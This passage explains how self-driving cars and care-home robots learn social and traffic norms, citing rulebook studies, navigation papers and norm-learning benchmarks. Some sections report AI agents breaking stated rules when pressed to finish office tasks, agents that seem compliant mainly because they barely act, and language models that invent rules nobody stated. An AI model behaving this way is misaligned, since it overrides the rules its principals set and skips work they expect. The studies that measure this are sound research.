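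Now suppose the driver behind isn't braking and would hit the car at 10 mph if it stopped. The car should roll through, because that does better than stopping on the highest-priority rule. The rulebook therefore allows the car to break the law to avoid a collision, but not to match what other drivers do.

The order of the rules can have uncomfortable results. Censi and colleagues simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 meters ahead of a test car, one in each lane, while the car was traveling at 9.5 meters per second. Under the braking limit they set, the car needed about 12.9 meters to stop. When all collisions ranked equally, the car planned to swerve into the opposite lane, where it would have more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the oncoming vehicle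 there at a higher speed. The researchers think regulators should settle such priorities after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers.

The rulebook also lets a designer write the safety rules by hand and have the car learn lower-priority details from local drivers, such as how much room to leave when passing a parked car. Censi and colleagues argue that this can never compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules always take priority. But those rules prevent only the dangers they cover. If they count collisions but not near misses, a car could learn to pass parked cars with 10 centimeters to spare, which would break no safety rule until someone opened a door and the car hit it.

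### Testing a rulebook against drivers' judgments

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) compared a driving rulebook with what people consider reasonable. They simulated cars driving through 92 traffic scenarios in different ways. Sixty-five experienced North American drivers watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable one, giving 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs. Experts had written the rulebook without seeing these judgments. They ranked its 14 rules, putting avoiding collisions at the top and obeying the speed limit near the bottom, below keeping enough distance from parked cars.

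The rulebook couldn't rank 118 of the pairs. On the rest, it matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9 percent of the time. The most accurate model trained on the judgments, a random forest, matched it 82.3 percent of the time, and the median participant 84.1 percent. So the experts lost little accuracy by writing the rules by hand, and anyone can see the reason for each of the rulebook's rankings.

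The rulebook also avoided a serious mistake. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one option and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 participants, 29 preferred hitting the vehicle, and the rulebook ranked that option higher too. The random forest and a simpler statistical model ranked hitting the pedestrian higher, even though about 14 percent of their training pairs included collisions.

The crowd's judgments also exposed weaknesses in the rulebook. In one pair, the car either passed far too close to a vehicle on its right or moved slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook gave priority to driving on the correct side, so it ranked the close pass higher, but all 14 participants preferred the other option. In a strict order, the smallest breach of one rule outweighs the largest breach of the rule below it. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches below a threshold learned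 from data. This seems sensible for lane position, but at a stop sign a tolerance of 3 mph would let cars roll through without stopping.

The scenarios contained no stop signs or traffic lights, so this study can't show what the participants think of rolling stops. The participants also watched from outside and had no reason to hurry, and the simulated traffic never reacted to the car.

### Whether a car should break rules to match traffic

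The best argument for matching traffic is that unexpected behavior is dangerous. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving self-driving cars in California, in which human drivers rear-ended the automated car in 57 percent of cases, often because it did something they didn't expect. About half of the drivers in the AAA survey think that keeping up with traffic is safer than obeying the limit. Drivers can also learn about the road from other cars. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, notes that drivers tend to copy those around them, and that when neighboring cars slow and stop, a driver can infer that someone may be crossing out of sight. The review also describes a car by Landolfi and Dragan that is rewarded for following other vehicles when this is safe.

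But these arguments support being predictable more than they support breaking the law. The 57 percent figure doesn't show that the cars were hit because they obeyed a rule, and it would be more informative alongside the figure for human-driven cars in similar traffic. A car can also make a full stop easy to predict by braking early and gently. Stopping fully adds very little time. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 meters per second squared, coming to a halt instead of rolling through at 3 mph takes about 0.7 seconds longer, plus however long it stands still. And a car can treat slowing traffic as a warning without speeding whenever other cars do.

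A full stop gives human drivers time to look around and shows other people what the car is going to do. A car with sensors on every side may not need the pause to look around, which could justify a rolling stop at an empty intersection. But a pedestrian who sees a car creep over the line can't tell whether it has detected them.

The case for matching traffic is stronger on a freeway. A car that does 65 mph while everyone else does 75 forces other drivers to keep changing lanes around it. It can reduce the problem by staying in the right lane, and it loses only about 75 seconds over 10 miles. If it sped up instead, it would add to the pressure on other drivers to match the faster traffic. This effect matters more for software than for one person, because a company's choice can apply to millions of cars.

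Strict compliance with traffic law goes too far if it allows no exceptions. A car that refuses to cross a solid line may wait behind a broken-down truck for hours, or hit an obstacle it could have steered around. A rulebook handles these cases by ranking a few purposes above the rule. The better default is for a car to obey the law unless one of these purposes requires an exception, and to learn from people how to do what the law leaves open, such as merging. If nearly everyone breaks a speed limit, and obeying it really is dangerous, the authorities should change the limit instead of leaving each manufacturer to choose its own.

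### Driving in a new country

Separating the three kinds of norm also helps when a car moves to a new country. Censi and colleagues propose a base set of rules that apply everywhere, to which designers add local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. They estimate that covering Massachusetts or Singapore fully would take about 200 rules.

A new rule is certain to preserve the car's existing preferences only if it ranks last, where it can only break ties. Many local laws need to rank higher. A rule to give way to trams, for example, has to outrank making progress and probably staying in lane, so designers would have to recheck the car's existing choices. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs to rank. Censi and colleagues would sort the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which leaves about 66 pairs of groups to rank.

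Agents can then learn local customs, such as how closely drivers merge, from recordings of local driving. This may not take much data, since in simulations by Cornelisse and colleagues, half an hour of human driving was enough to improve how agents behaved around other cars. The recordings will also include drivers breaking the law, but if agents rank the law above custom, they won't copy a violation just because it is common.

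Even when a rule is the same everywhere, a car needs local data to predict whether people will follow it. After driving in Nagoya, where almost all pedestrians who reach a red light wait, a car would need to learn that most in Strasbourg don't, though its duty to stop for them is the same in both cities.

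## Learning how robots should move among people

A self-driving car can get many of its rules from traffic law, but no similar law covers how robots should move through hallways. A robot delivering snacks in a care home has to learn how much room to leave people, which side to pass on, how to wait in line, when to yield at doors, and that it should not cut through groups. Tracking pedestrians with a camera captures part of each norm, but the robot also needs to know whether people will treat it as they treat one another.

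| Norm | What pedestrian tracks show | What may differ for a robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal distance | How close people come to one another | People may want more room from a machine |
| Passing side | Which side people take | Probably little |
| Not cutting through groups | Whether people walk around others who stand together | Whether the group minds a small robot |
| Queueing | The order in which people reach the counter | Whether a robot is owed a place in line |
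| Yielding at doors | Who goes through first | Whether a robot should ever go first |

Which side to pass people on is the easiest norm to learn from tracks of people's movements, since the robot only has to do what everyone else does. Queues and doors are much harder. Tracks show that residents are served in the order they arrive, but not whether a robot collecting snacks for six people should wait its turn or let every resident go ahead of it. At a door, two people often settle who goes first with a glance, which tracks don't record, and a robot without arms needs someone to open the door.

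### Predicting everyone's path together

A robot that predicts where people will walk, and then plans a path around them, can conclude that there is no way through a busy hallway. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. People get through because they make room for one another. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore model joint trajectories, each of which is a set of paths for everyone involved, including the robot. The probability of a joint trajectory x is

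p(x) ∝ exp(−θ · f(x)),

where f(x) is a list of features and θ is a list of weights. The features are travel time, squared speed, squared acceleration, closeness to other people, and closeness to the nearest obstacle, each added up along everyone's path. Closeness is one divided by the squared distance, so halving the distance makes it four times as large.

The method learns the weights from recordings of people by matching feature averages, as Abbeel and Ng's does. Many behaviors can have the same averages, so Kretzschmar and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond those averages.

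The model treats the choice of which side to pass on separately from the exact path. Two joint trajectories belong to the same class if one can be gradually bent into the other without a collision, so passing on the left and passing on the right are different classes. The model assigns a probability to each class and then to the paths within it, which keeps it from averaging left and right passes into a path that leads to a collision. The probability of a class depends on which side each pair passes on, how many groups someone walks through, and the cost of the best path in the class.

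Suppose 90 percent of residents pass on the right when both sides are equally easy. In the model, this gives the right side an advantage of log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2 units of cost. If a laundry cart adds 3 units to the path cost on the right, and path cost has a weight of 1, the left side has an advantage of 0.8 units and the probability of passing on the right falls to 31 percent. The robot passes on the left because it follows the most likely path in the most likely class.

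The demonstrations were recordings of people walking. In one dataset, four people walked between numbered points in a room of about 11 by 8 meters for an hour, which gave 81 joint trajectories. The researchers had them memorize newspaper articles at each point so that they wouldn't think about how they walked. The other dataset contained 71 joint trajectories of three to five pedestrians, recorded over 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. On held-out recordings from both datasets, the method predicted positions more accurately than three other models, though all four were given each person's final position.

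The researchers also showed ten people animations of recorded and generated paths and asked which were human. Viewers judged 79 percent of the human paths to be human, compared with 68 percent of those from the new model and 35 percent of those from the social forces model, which treats pedestrians as if they attract and repel one another.

Finally, they compared the method in ten simulated hallway encounters with a conventional planner that assumed pedestrians would keep walking at a constant velocity.

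| Method | Closest approach | Average speed | Time steps blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| Planner that keeps 0.2 m away | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| Planner that keeps 0.8 m away | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The learned model left almost as much room as the cautious planner and moved twice as fast. But the pedestrians in this test were recordings of two people making way for a third person, so they made way for the simulated robot whatever it did. The researchers also ran a robotic wheelchair among real people, which is better evidence. In one trial, two people walking side by side blocked the hallway, and the wheelchair correctly predicted that they would make room. In another, a pedestrian insisted on the side the wheelchair had planned to use, so the wheelchair changed its plan and gave way.

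These trials show that the approach can work, but not how often. In a care home, the robot would also meet residents who can't easily step aside, such as people with walking frames. A model learned from healthy adults would overestimate how much these residents can move out of the way, so the robot should plan to do most of the avoiding itself.

### Penalizing the wrong side

A designer who already knows the passing convention can put it directly into the reward. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue that it is hard to specify exactly how people avoid one another but easy to specify what violates a social norm. They add that matching features of human movement, such as the distance between pedestrians, is unreliable because these features vary from person to person, and even between one person's attempts at the same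 encounter.

The agents get a reward for reaching their destinations and a penalty for collisions or coming too close. To teach them to keep right, training adds a penalty when an oncoming agent is 1 to 4 meters ahead and up to 2 meters to the right. Similar penalty zones are used for crossing and overtaking. The zones don't need to be exact, since shrinking them by 30 percent slowed training but had little effect on the resulting policy.

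These agents trained among copies of themselves in random simulated encounters, without human demonstrations of the norm. The table shows how often they followed the right-handed rules in 200 two-agent test cases, and how much longer they took than if they had gone straight to their destinations.

| Training | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No norm penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
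| Penalty for breaking right-handed rules | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |
| Penalty for breaking left-handed rules | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |

The first row shows that agents can develop conventions by themselves, but not necessarily human ones. These agents usually kept right when they met, but they also tended to overtake on the right, which people who keep right generally don't do. Adding the penalty corrected this and lengthened each trip by a few hundredths of a second. With four agents, compliance with the right-handed rules fell to between 70 and 88 percent. The test counted violations using the same zones as the training penalty, so it shows that the agents learned the designers' definition of the norm, not that people would agree with that definition.

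Chen and colleagues then sent a robot to ten random destinations in a building with ordinary foot traffic. It traveled at about walking speed, and around ten people a minute came within two meters of it. A safety driver walked about five meters behind and never had to intervene. The researchers say the robot generally respected social norms, but they don't report asking the people it passed whether it did.

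This approach takes little work when the norm is as simple as keeping right. The designer can adapt the robot to a country where people keep left by mirroring the zones and retraining, whereas Kretzschmar and colleagues' method needs new recordings. But this approach can't capture a norm nobody has described, such as residents leaving extra room outside one particular door.

### Learning from people who drive the robot

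Pedestrian tracks show how people move around each other. To learn how a robot should move around them, a designer can have people drive one. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) records four people, including two of the researchers, using a joystick to steer a four-legged robot and a wheeled one through crowds, buildings and streets on the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. The dataset contains 138 trajectories, covering 25 miles and 8.7 hours, with the joystick commands and the robots' sensor data.

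The researchers tagged each trajectory with the kinds of encounter in it. The dataset has many more examples of some norms than others. The robots passed groups in conversation in 38 trajectories and waited for someone to open a door in 15, but crossed a line of people in only 6. No tag covers joining a line, so the snack robot would have to learn that elsewhere.

Karnan and colleagues used the data to test whether there is more than one acceptable way to drive. They trained a classifier on 12 drives by two demonstrators along the same road and tested it on 4 others. From ten seconds of data, it identified the driver 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They conclude that several strategies are socially compliant. That is plausible, but with so few drives, the classifier may have relied partly on the conditions on a particular day. They also assumed that all the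 drives were compliant, so the result shows that the drivers had different styles, but not that bystanders found both acceptable.

They also trained a policy by behavioral cloning and tested it with 14 people, who either stood in the robot's way or walked toward it. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated it 4.39 for being considerate and 4.71 for safety. A standard planner that treats people like any other obstacle got 2.86 and 2.89. This is direct evidence that people noticed and liked the difference, but the standard planner is a weak baseline because it has no social behavior, and each test involved only one person. The policy was also trained to minimize squared error, so it may average demonstrations of passing on the left and on the right into a path between the two.

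Because the demonstrator drives the robot, the data show how bystanders react to a robot rather than to a person. But the demonstrator walked about two meters behind it, and people may be more relaxed around a robot when someone is obviously supervising it. The data also come from one city, and the researchers warn that they may contain regional habits such as keeping to the right.

*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning methods, notes that SCAND does not record rewards. It concludes that no existing dataset fully supports training a reinforcement learning policy for social settings from start to finish, because real recordings are too limited and synthetic ones are not realistic enough. It recommends training robots in simulation and using human demonstrations to add social awareness, much as Cornelisse and colleagues did with driving agents.

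### How much room to leave in two countries

The distance a robot should keep from people may depend on the country. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, asked 8,943 people in 42 countries to mark on a drawing how close someone could come during a conversation without making them uncomfortable. For a stranger, the answers averaged about 140 cm in Romania and 80 cm in Argentina, according to The Psychologist.

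Suppose a designer uses these figures as minimum clearances for a robot. The robot and a pedestrian are each 0.5 meters wide and stay 0.1 meters from opposite walls, so the most room they can leave between them is the corridor's width minus 1.2 meters.

| Corridor width | Most room possible | Argentina (0.8 m) | Romania (1.4 m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 m | 0.5 m | Can't pass | Can't pass |
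| 2.0 m | 0.8 m | Just passes | Can't pass |
| 2.6 m | 1.4 m | Passes | Just passes |

In the 2-meter corridor, the robot could pass people in Argentina but would have to back out whenever it met someone in Romania. Stopping against the wall wouldn't help, since it would still be too close to the person. Romanians walk past one another in corridors this wide, so the survey figure can't be their norm for passing.

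The survey is better used to adjust a distance the designer has measured. If people in Argentina are comfortable when the robot passes at 0.4 meters, the ratio of the two survey figures suggests trying 0.7 meters in Romania. Both distances fit in the 2-meter corridor. In the 1.7-meter corridor, the robot in Romania would have 0.2 meters too little room, so the distance should be a soft constraint that the robot can relax while slowing down and keeping to the wall. The ratio is only a starting guess, because nobody in the survey was thinking about passing or robots.

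The figures also need some care because only 56 of the participants were Romanian, and 8 of those were men. The article gives 135.1 cm as the overall average distance from a stranger, which appears to be a mistake. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) ranks the United States 13th closest, at about 35 inches (89 cm). With 13 countries at or below 89 cm and none much above 140, the average across countries can't be more than about 124 cm. The 135.1 matches the intercept of the article's regression model, so a designer shouldn't use it as a worldwide default.

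### Why human-like paths are not enough

Researchers often score a navigation policy by how far its path is from the one a person took. This can give a worse path a better score. Suppose a person passed a pedestrian by stepping half a meter to the right. A robot that moves half a meter to the left is one meter from that person's path, while a robot that drives straight at the pedestrian is only half a meter from it and scores better.

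People may also react differently to the robot than they did to the person in the recording. They might stop to look at it, block it to see what happens, or move much further out of its way. The recorded path could then be a poor choice even if the robot copied it perfectly.

Comfort is harder still, because someone who feels uneasy may keep walking exactly as before. Kretzschmar and colleagues' model came within 0.34 meters of pedestrians. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.45 meters as the boundary of "intimate" distance. The designer would have to ask residents whether they would mind a robot that close for a second in a narrow hallway.

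Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behavior so that the experience of those around it is no worse, and perhaps better. Their eight principles are safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding other agents, proactivity and fitting the context. Social competency means following norms, such as passing on the locally expected side, so a robot can follow every norm and still do badly on the other principles. For instance, legibility, which means that people can tell where the robot is going, might require it to move to one side earlier than a person would, making its path less human-like but easier to predict.

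The first seven principles can be goals to optimize, weighted according to context. A robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite, and a delivery robot should arguably keep further away from people than one guiding a visitor. Some good behavior doesn't appear in a path. Francis and colleagues suggest that a robot that has to pass close to someone could say "excuse me", and that one waiting at an elevator could invite a person to enter first.

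They distinguish measures computed from the robot's motion, people's own ratings, and measures learned from data. For the snack robot, a designer could log the delivery time and the closest distance to a person on every trip, then ask residents about a sample of encounters, including some at doors and in lines. The log would record that the robot passed Mrs. Ortiz at 0.4 meters, and she could say whether that was too close.

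People can also correct the robot on the spot. Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020) had people push on a robot's force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to pass them, then applied inverse reinforcement learning to those demonstrations. A push is better evidence of what someone wants from a robot than a recording of how they walk past other people. The method works less well for residents who are too frail or too polite to push.

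### Norms from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, could supply some of the information missing from tracks. It might recognize from a camera image that five people standing near the counter are in line, or that two people facing each other are talking. A planner could then treat the space between them as occupied.

Such a model's advice can draw on three kinds of training data, which differ as evidence of a norm. Pretraining text mostly reflects what people write about good manners, which is closer to an injunctive norm than to a record of conduct, and it may carry the Western slant that Zhao and colleagues describe. Annotated images add their labelers' judgments. Data like SCAND's joystick commands add observed behavior, along with the drivers' habits. If the model's output is that the robot should wait behind everyone in the snack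 line, a designer can't tell from that output alone whether it reflects the custom of the ward, an annotator's opinion or general etiquette.

The model also has to respond quickly. If the robot and a resident walk toward each other at 1.2 meters per second each, the gap shrinks by 2.4 meters for every second the model takes to respond. Yang and colleagues therefore had to train a small network to copy their language model. Another solution is to use the large model for decisions that can be made slowly, such as where the line ends, and a fast planner for collision avoidance.

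A model could answer questions about pictures correctly and still make a robot move in ways that people nearby find unpleasant, so designers should also test the whole robot with people walking around it. Karnan and colleagues' trial is a reasonable template if designers add a stronger planner for comparison and put more than one person in the hallway.

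## Testing whether the agent has learned the norm

Counting how often the trained snack robot breaks the norm can be a misleading test, since the count may be low just because the norm rarely applies. If the robot meets a line on one trip in fifty and always pushes in, it breaks the norm on only 2 percent of trips.

An agent can also commit few violations because it does very little. In NormGym, Li and colleagues trained simple reinforcement learning agents to run errands under a hidden norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of agent reached all its goals in a familiar room, but did so without a violation in only 6.7 percent of episodes. With the penalties, it reached 10.7 percent of its goals, and the share of episodes it finished without a violation rose only to 8.0 percent. It spent more than half its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of episodes it only waited.

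A better measure is joint success, which Li and colleagues define as finishing the task without violating the norm. They also designed every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A program that ignores the norm therefore finishes every task but has a joint success rate of zero.

### New situations under the same norm

The designer should first check whether the robot still follows the norm when the details change. A robot that has only learned to stop on a particular floor tile will seem to wait in line, but it will stop in the wrong place when the line forms somewhere else.

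Li and colleagues tested this with language models. A newcomer joins a simulated community of six to ten agents that enforces one of 50 norms. The researchers made the norms arbitrary so that a model could not have learned them from its training text. Each test has three stages.

1. The newcomer spends 200 steps in a café, running errands such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks it for one step. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from. At each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is.
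2. The researchers freeze the newcomer's last answer.
3. The newcomer runs three new errands in the café and three in a layout it has never seen, such as a bank or a library.

The table shows joint success in the café for the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column shows GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success when the researchers told it the norm.

| Family of norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
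| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access (12) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Procedure (11) | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Coordination (16) | The line at the counter must zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Allocation (11) | Only one agent at a time may be in a marked zone | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% |
| All 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% |

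Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 24.0 percent, and none of the four smaller models exceeded 3.3 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 percent of its goals, so the errands were not the problem. Its joint success fell only to 51.3 percent in places it had never seen, so the change of layout was not the problem either. Most of what the models learned in the café carried over to the new places.

Li and colleagues also report 88.0 percent for people, but this is the best performance on each of 25 norms rather than an average. Fifty people tried two norms each, so each norm got about four attempts. If each attempt had a 41 percent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). People can therefore solve most of these tests, but the average person may do no better than Claude Opus 5.

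### Learning from other people's mistakes

The main finding in NormGym is that the models' stated beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others commit violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps. People said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

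In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move when they are near a member of another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it observed other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it dropped the rule only after it was sanctioned itself. Every violation in NormGym is sanctioned immediately, so a Bayesian learner would have rejected the rule after the first such move. A care-home robot that learned this way would have to push past several residents before it learned not to.

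The models also invented rules. When the researchers split Claude Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43 percent were classed as additions that the norm neither stated nor implied. In one case, the model correctly described how the line should bend but also invented an exit route and several areas to avoid. A robot that obeys invented rules may take long detours without ever violating the norm. The 43 percent figure is approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, classified the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored how accurate the beliefs were, and human raters agreed with about 70 percent of the scores they checked.

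Training on similar norms helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version was trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its score on these exercises under the held-out norms rose from 39.7 to 70.2 percent. In the full test, its joint success rose from 0 to 13.7 percent (7 of 51 episodes), but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching other agents.

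A norm is easier to learn in NormGym than in a care home in several ways. The norm never changes, every sanction is public and immediate, and the other agents follow a script. The newcomer also has to state its belief about the norm at every step, which reveals that there is one to find. But real norms are usually less arbitrary, so a robot can often guess them from prior knowledge.

### When breaking the norm pays

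NormGym does not test whether an agent still obeys a norm when it would gain by breaking it. Each errand has two goals worth 10 points each, and a violation loses 20 points, so a violation never raises the total score. A designer needs a separate test in which the gain from breaking the norm varies. A robot with a fixed penalty for pushing into the snack line will obey the norm only while it gains less than the penalty by pushing in. The robot fails if its violation rate stays near zero while the line is short and then climbs as the line gets longer.

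In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in which an agent cannot finish its task without breaking a rule. They gave 12 language models office work in 97 scenarios, with nobody available to grant an exception. In half the runs, they pressed the agents to keep going until the task was done. The pressure raised the violation rate from 32.2 to 43.6 percent when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7 to 8.5 percent when the user had stated it.

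Nearly all the violations of document rules happened after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, so ignorance doesn't explain them. Like a rule in a document, a norm that a robot learns by watching nurses comes from its surroundings rather than from an instruction, so it might be just as easy to override. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

When a task can't be completed without breaking the rule, joint success is not a useful measure because no agent can achieve it. The agent should stop short and report the problem, but an agent that never started would also count as compliant. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the agents the same tasks without the rule. One model, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tools, so some of its apparent compliance came from not doing the work.

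### A shared habit that is not a norm

Suppose all the staff in the recordings stop at the notice board on their way to the counter, though nobody would mind if the robot went straight past. A robot that stops there too has copied a habit along with the norm. A violation count won't show this because stopping breaks no rule. To test for it, the designer can train one robot on recordings with the habit and another on recordings without it, then compare how often each stops.

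Li and colleagues ran a test like this on eight norms for which GPT-5.6 Sol had already achieved 100 percent joint success. They made all the other agents share an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms and did worse on two, both of which forbade leaving by a particular door. For one of these, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses. Because the test covered only norms the model had already learned, it provides little evidence about norms the model had only partly learned.

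Models did much worse in Wynn and colleagues' discussions of exam questions than in NormGym, and many copied unenforced habits more often than they followed the norm. Under the 200-word limit, the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its compliance. One likely reason is that NormGym marks the offender at the moment of the violation, whereas Wynn and colleagues' newcomers got only a refusal after a whole message. Like most real disapproval, the refusal did not show what had caused it.

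### Telling the agent the norm

An agent that fails these tests may not know the norm, or may know it but fail to act on it. The designer can find out which by telling the agent the norm and repeating the test. When researchers did this with GPT-5.6 Sol in NormGym, its joint success rose from 44.0 to 90.7 percent, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. If a robot can't take instructions in words, the designer can replace its learned penalty with a handwritten one of the same size and retrain the robot.

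The same control is useful for norms that a model may have already learned. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 550 simulated scenes, each with an everyday goal and a first-person image. The models could reach the goal with or without breaking a familiar norm, such as waiting in a queue or washing a dish after using it. The instructions did not mention the norm unless the researchers added guidance.

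| Guidance | Kept the norm | Kept the norm and reached the goal | Kept the norm but missed the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 4.4% |
| The general type of norm | 43.9% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| The specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 13.2% |

Without guidance, the models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials, mostly by breaking the norm. In the tasks that used a dish, they never washed it unprompted, but did so 42.7 percent of the time when told the rule. Training had surely taught them that people wash dishes, so they must have failed to recognize that the norm applied.

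A further experiment with one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, supports this. When Zhao and colleagues described the relevant facts of the scene without stating the norm, the model's compliance rose from 21.6 to 67.1 percent. Giving the model five general norms from a database raised compliance only to 24.5 percent.

The last column of the table shows another reason not to rely on violation counts. Stating the rule made the models keep the norm much more often, but it also tripled the share of trials in which they kept the norm and failed at the task. Even with the rule stated, they broke the norm in more than a third of trials. In these scenes, the models needed more than knowledge of the norm to follow it reliably and complete the task.

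Other tests ask a model to recognize good behavior instead of producing it. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model has to choose what to do next and why. The best model chose both the right action and the right reason 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. The researchers attributed more than 70 percent of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and fewer than 25 percent to misreading the video.

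Those scores are for models from 2025, so they don't show what current models can do. The human score is high partly because the researchers designed the questions for strong human agreement, which probably excludes many contested norms. Everyone who checked the answers was from the United States.

Tests of familiar norms are a good way to find out how a robot will behave on its first day in a care home. But a model can do well on them from its training text alone, so they can't show whether it will learn the customs of a particular ward. A designer needs something like NormGym to test that.

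### Asking the people affected

A robot can follow a norm perfectly and still bother the people around it. The norm may suit the nurses better than the residents, or residents may want a robot to behave differently from a person. So far the tests have only measured compliance with someone's definition of the norm. Similarly, Rezaei and colleagues intend their questions to describe norms, not to advise on what the norms should be.

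The designer should therefore show residents particular encounters and ask whether the robot did what people here normally do, and whether they are happy for it to do that. If residents answer yes to the first question and no to the second, the robot has learned the custom correctly, so more training on the same recordings won't help and the designer has to change the robot's objective. Approval doesn't prove that a norm is good, as Kim, Hooker and Donaldson argue, but widespread objection is a strong reason to stop.

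A small survey can miss many objections. If 20 randomly chosen residents all say they are happy, up to 14 percent of residents could still object (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Residents may also hesitate to criticize equipment that the staff like, so someone from outside the home should survey them.

### Results by group

An average can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 90 percent of the robot's encounters are with people on foot and 10 percent with people in wheelchairs. If its joint success rate is 99 percent with the first group and 59 percent with the second, the average over all encounters is still 95 percent.

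The designer should report each test's results separately for groups the robot might affect differently, such as wheelchair users, people with poor hearing and night staff. The results should include deliveries as well as violations, because a robot could avoid offending wheelchair users by never serving them. Small differences between groups take much more data to detect than large ones. If the robot breaks the norm in 10 percent of encounters with one group and 5 percent with another, the designer needs about 430 encounters with each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

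### A scorecard for one robot

Suppose a designer has trained a snack robot with a learned penalty for cutting into the line. The robot's log from an ordinary month shows one violation in 200 trips. The designer sets the pass marks in advance, runs each simulated test 100 times, and then surveys 40 residents. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
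| New situations: the line forms in another room or bends around a pillar | 85% joint success | 88% | Pass |
| Temptation: pushing in saves up to 10 minutes | At most 5 violations | 31 violations | Fail |
| Irrelevant habit: staff in the recordings stop at the notice board | At most 5 more stops than a robot trained without the habit | 4 stops against 3 | Pass |
| Told the norm: a handwritten penalty of the same size | None, since this is a control | 90% joint success in new situations, 30 violations under temptation | |
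| Endorsement by residents | 80% accept how it behaves | 34 of 40 (85%) | Pass |
| By group, in new situations | At least 80% joint success for each group | 76 of 80 runs with nobody in a wheelchair, 12 of 20 with a wheelchair user in line | Fail |

Under temptation, the robot broke the norm almost as often with the control's handwritten penalty as with the learned one, so it wasn't failing to recognize the violation. Nearly all the violations came when pushing in would save more than 7 minutes, which suggests that the penalty is equivalent to about 7 minutes of waiting. The designer can raise the penalty until the robot also waits through the longest lines.

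The handwritten penalty barely helped with wheelchair users either, raising joint success from 12 to 13 of 20 runs. The designer then gave the robot a correct list of who was in line, similar to the scene descriptions in NormAct, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. The robot's camera software had not been counting people in wheelchairs as part of the line, so the robot went in front of them. Training the software on recordings that include wheelchair users might fix this, but a larger penalty wouldn't.

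The robot passed the survey overall, but four of the five wheelchair users among the 40 residents objected to how it behaved. The designer should keep the robot away from the snack line until both problems are fixed, then run all the tests again, because a larger penalty could make the robot stay back from the counter even when nobody is waiting.
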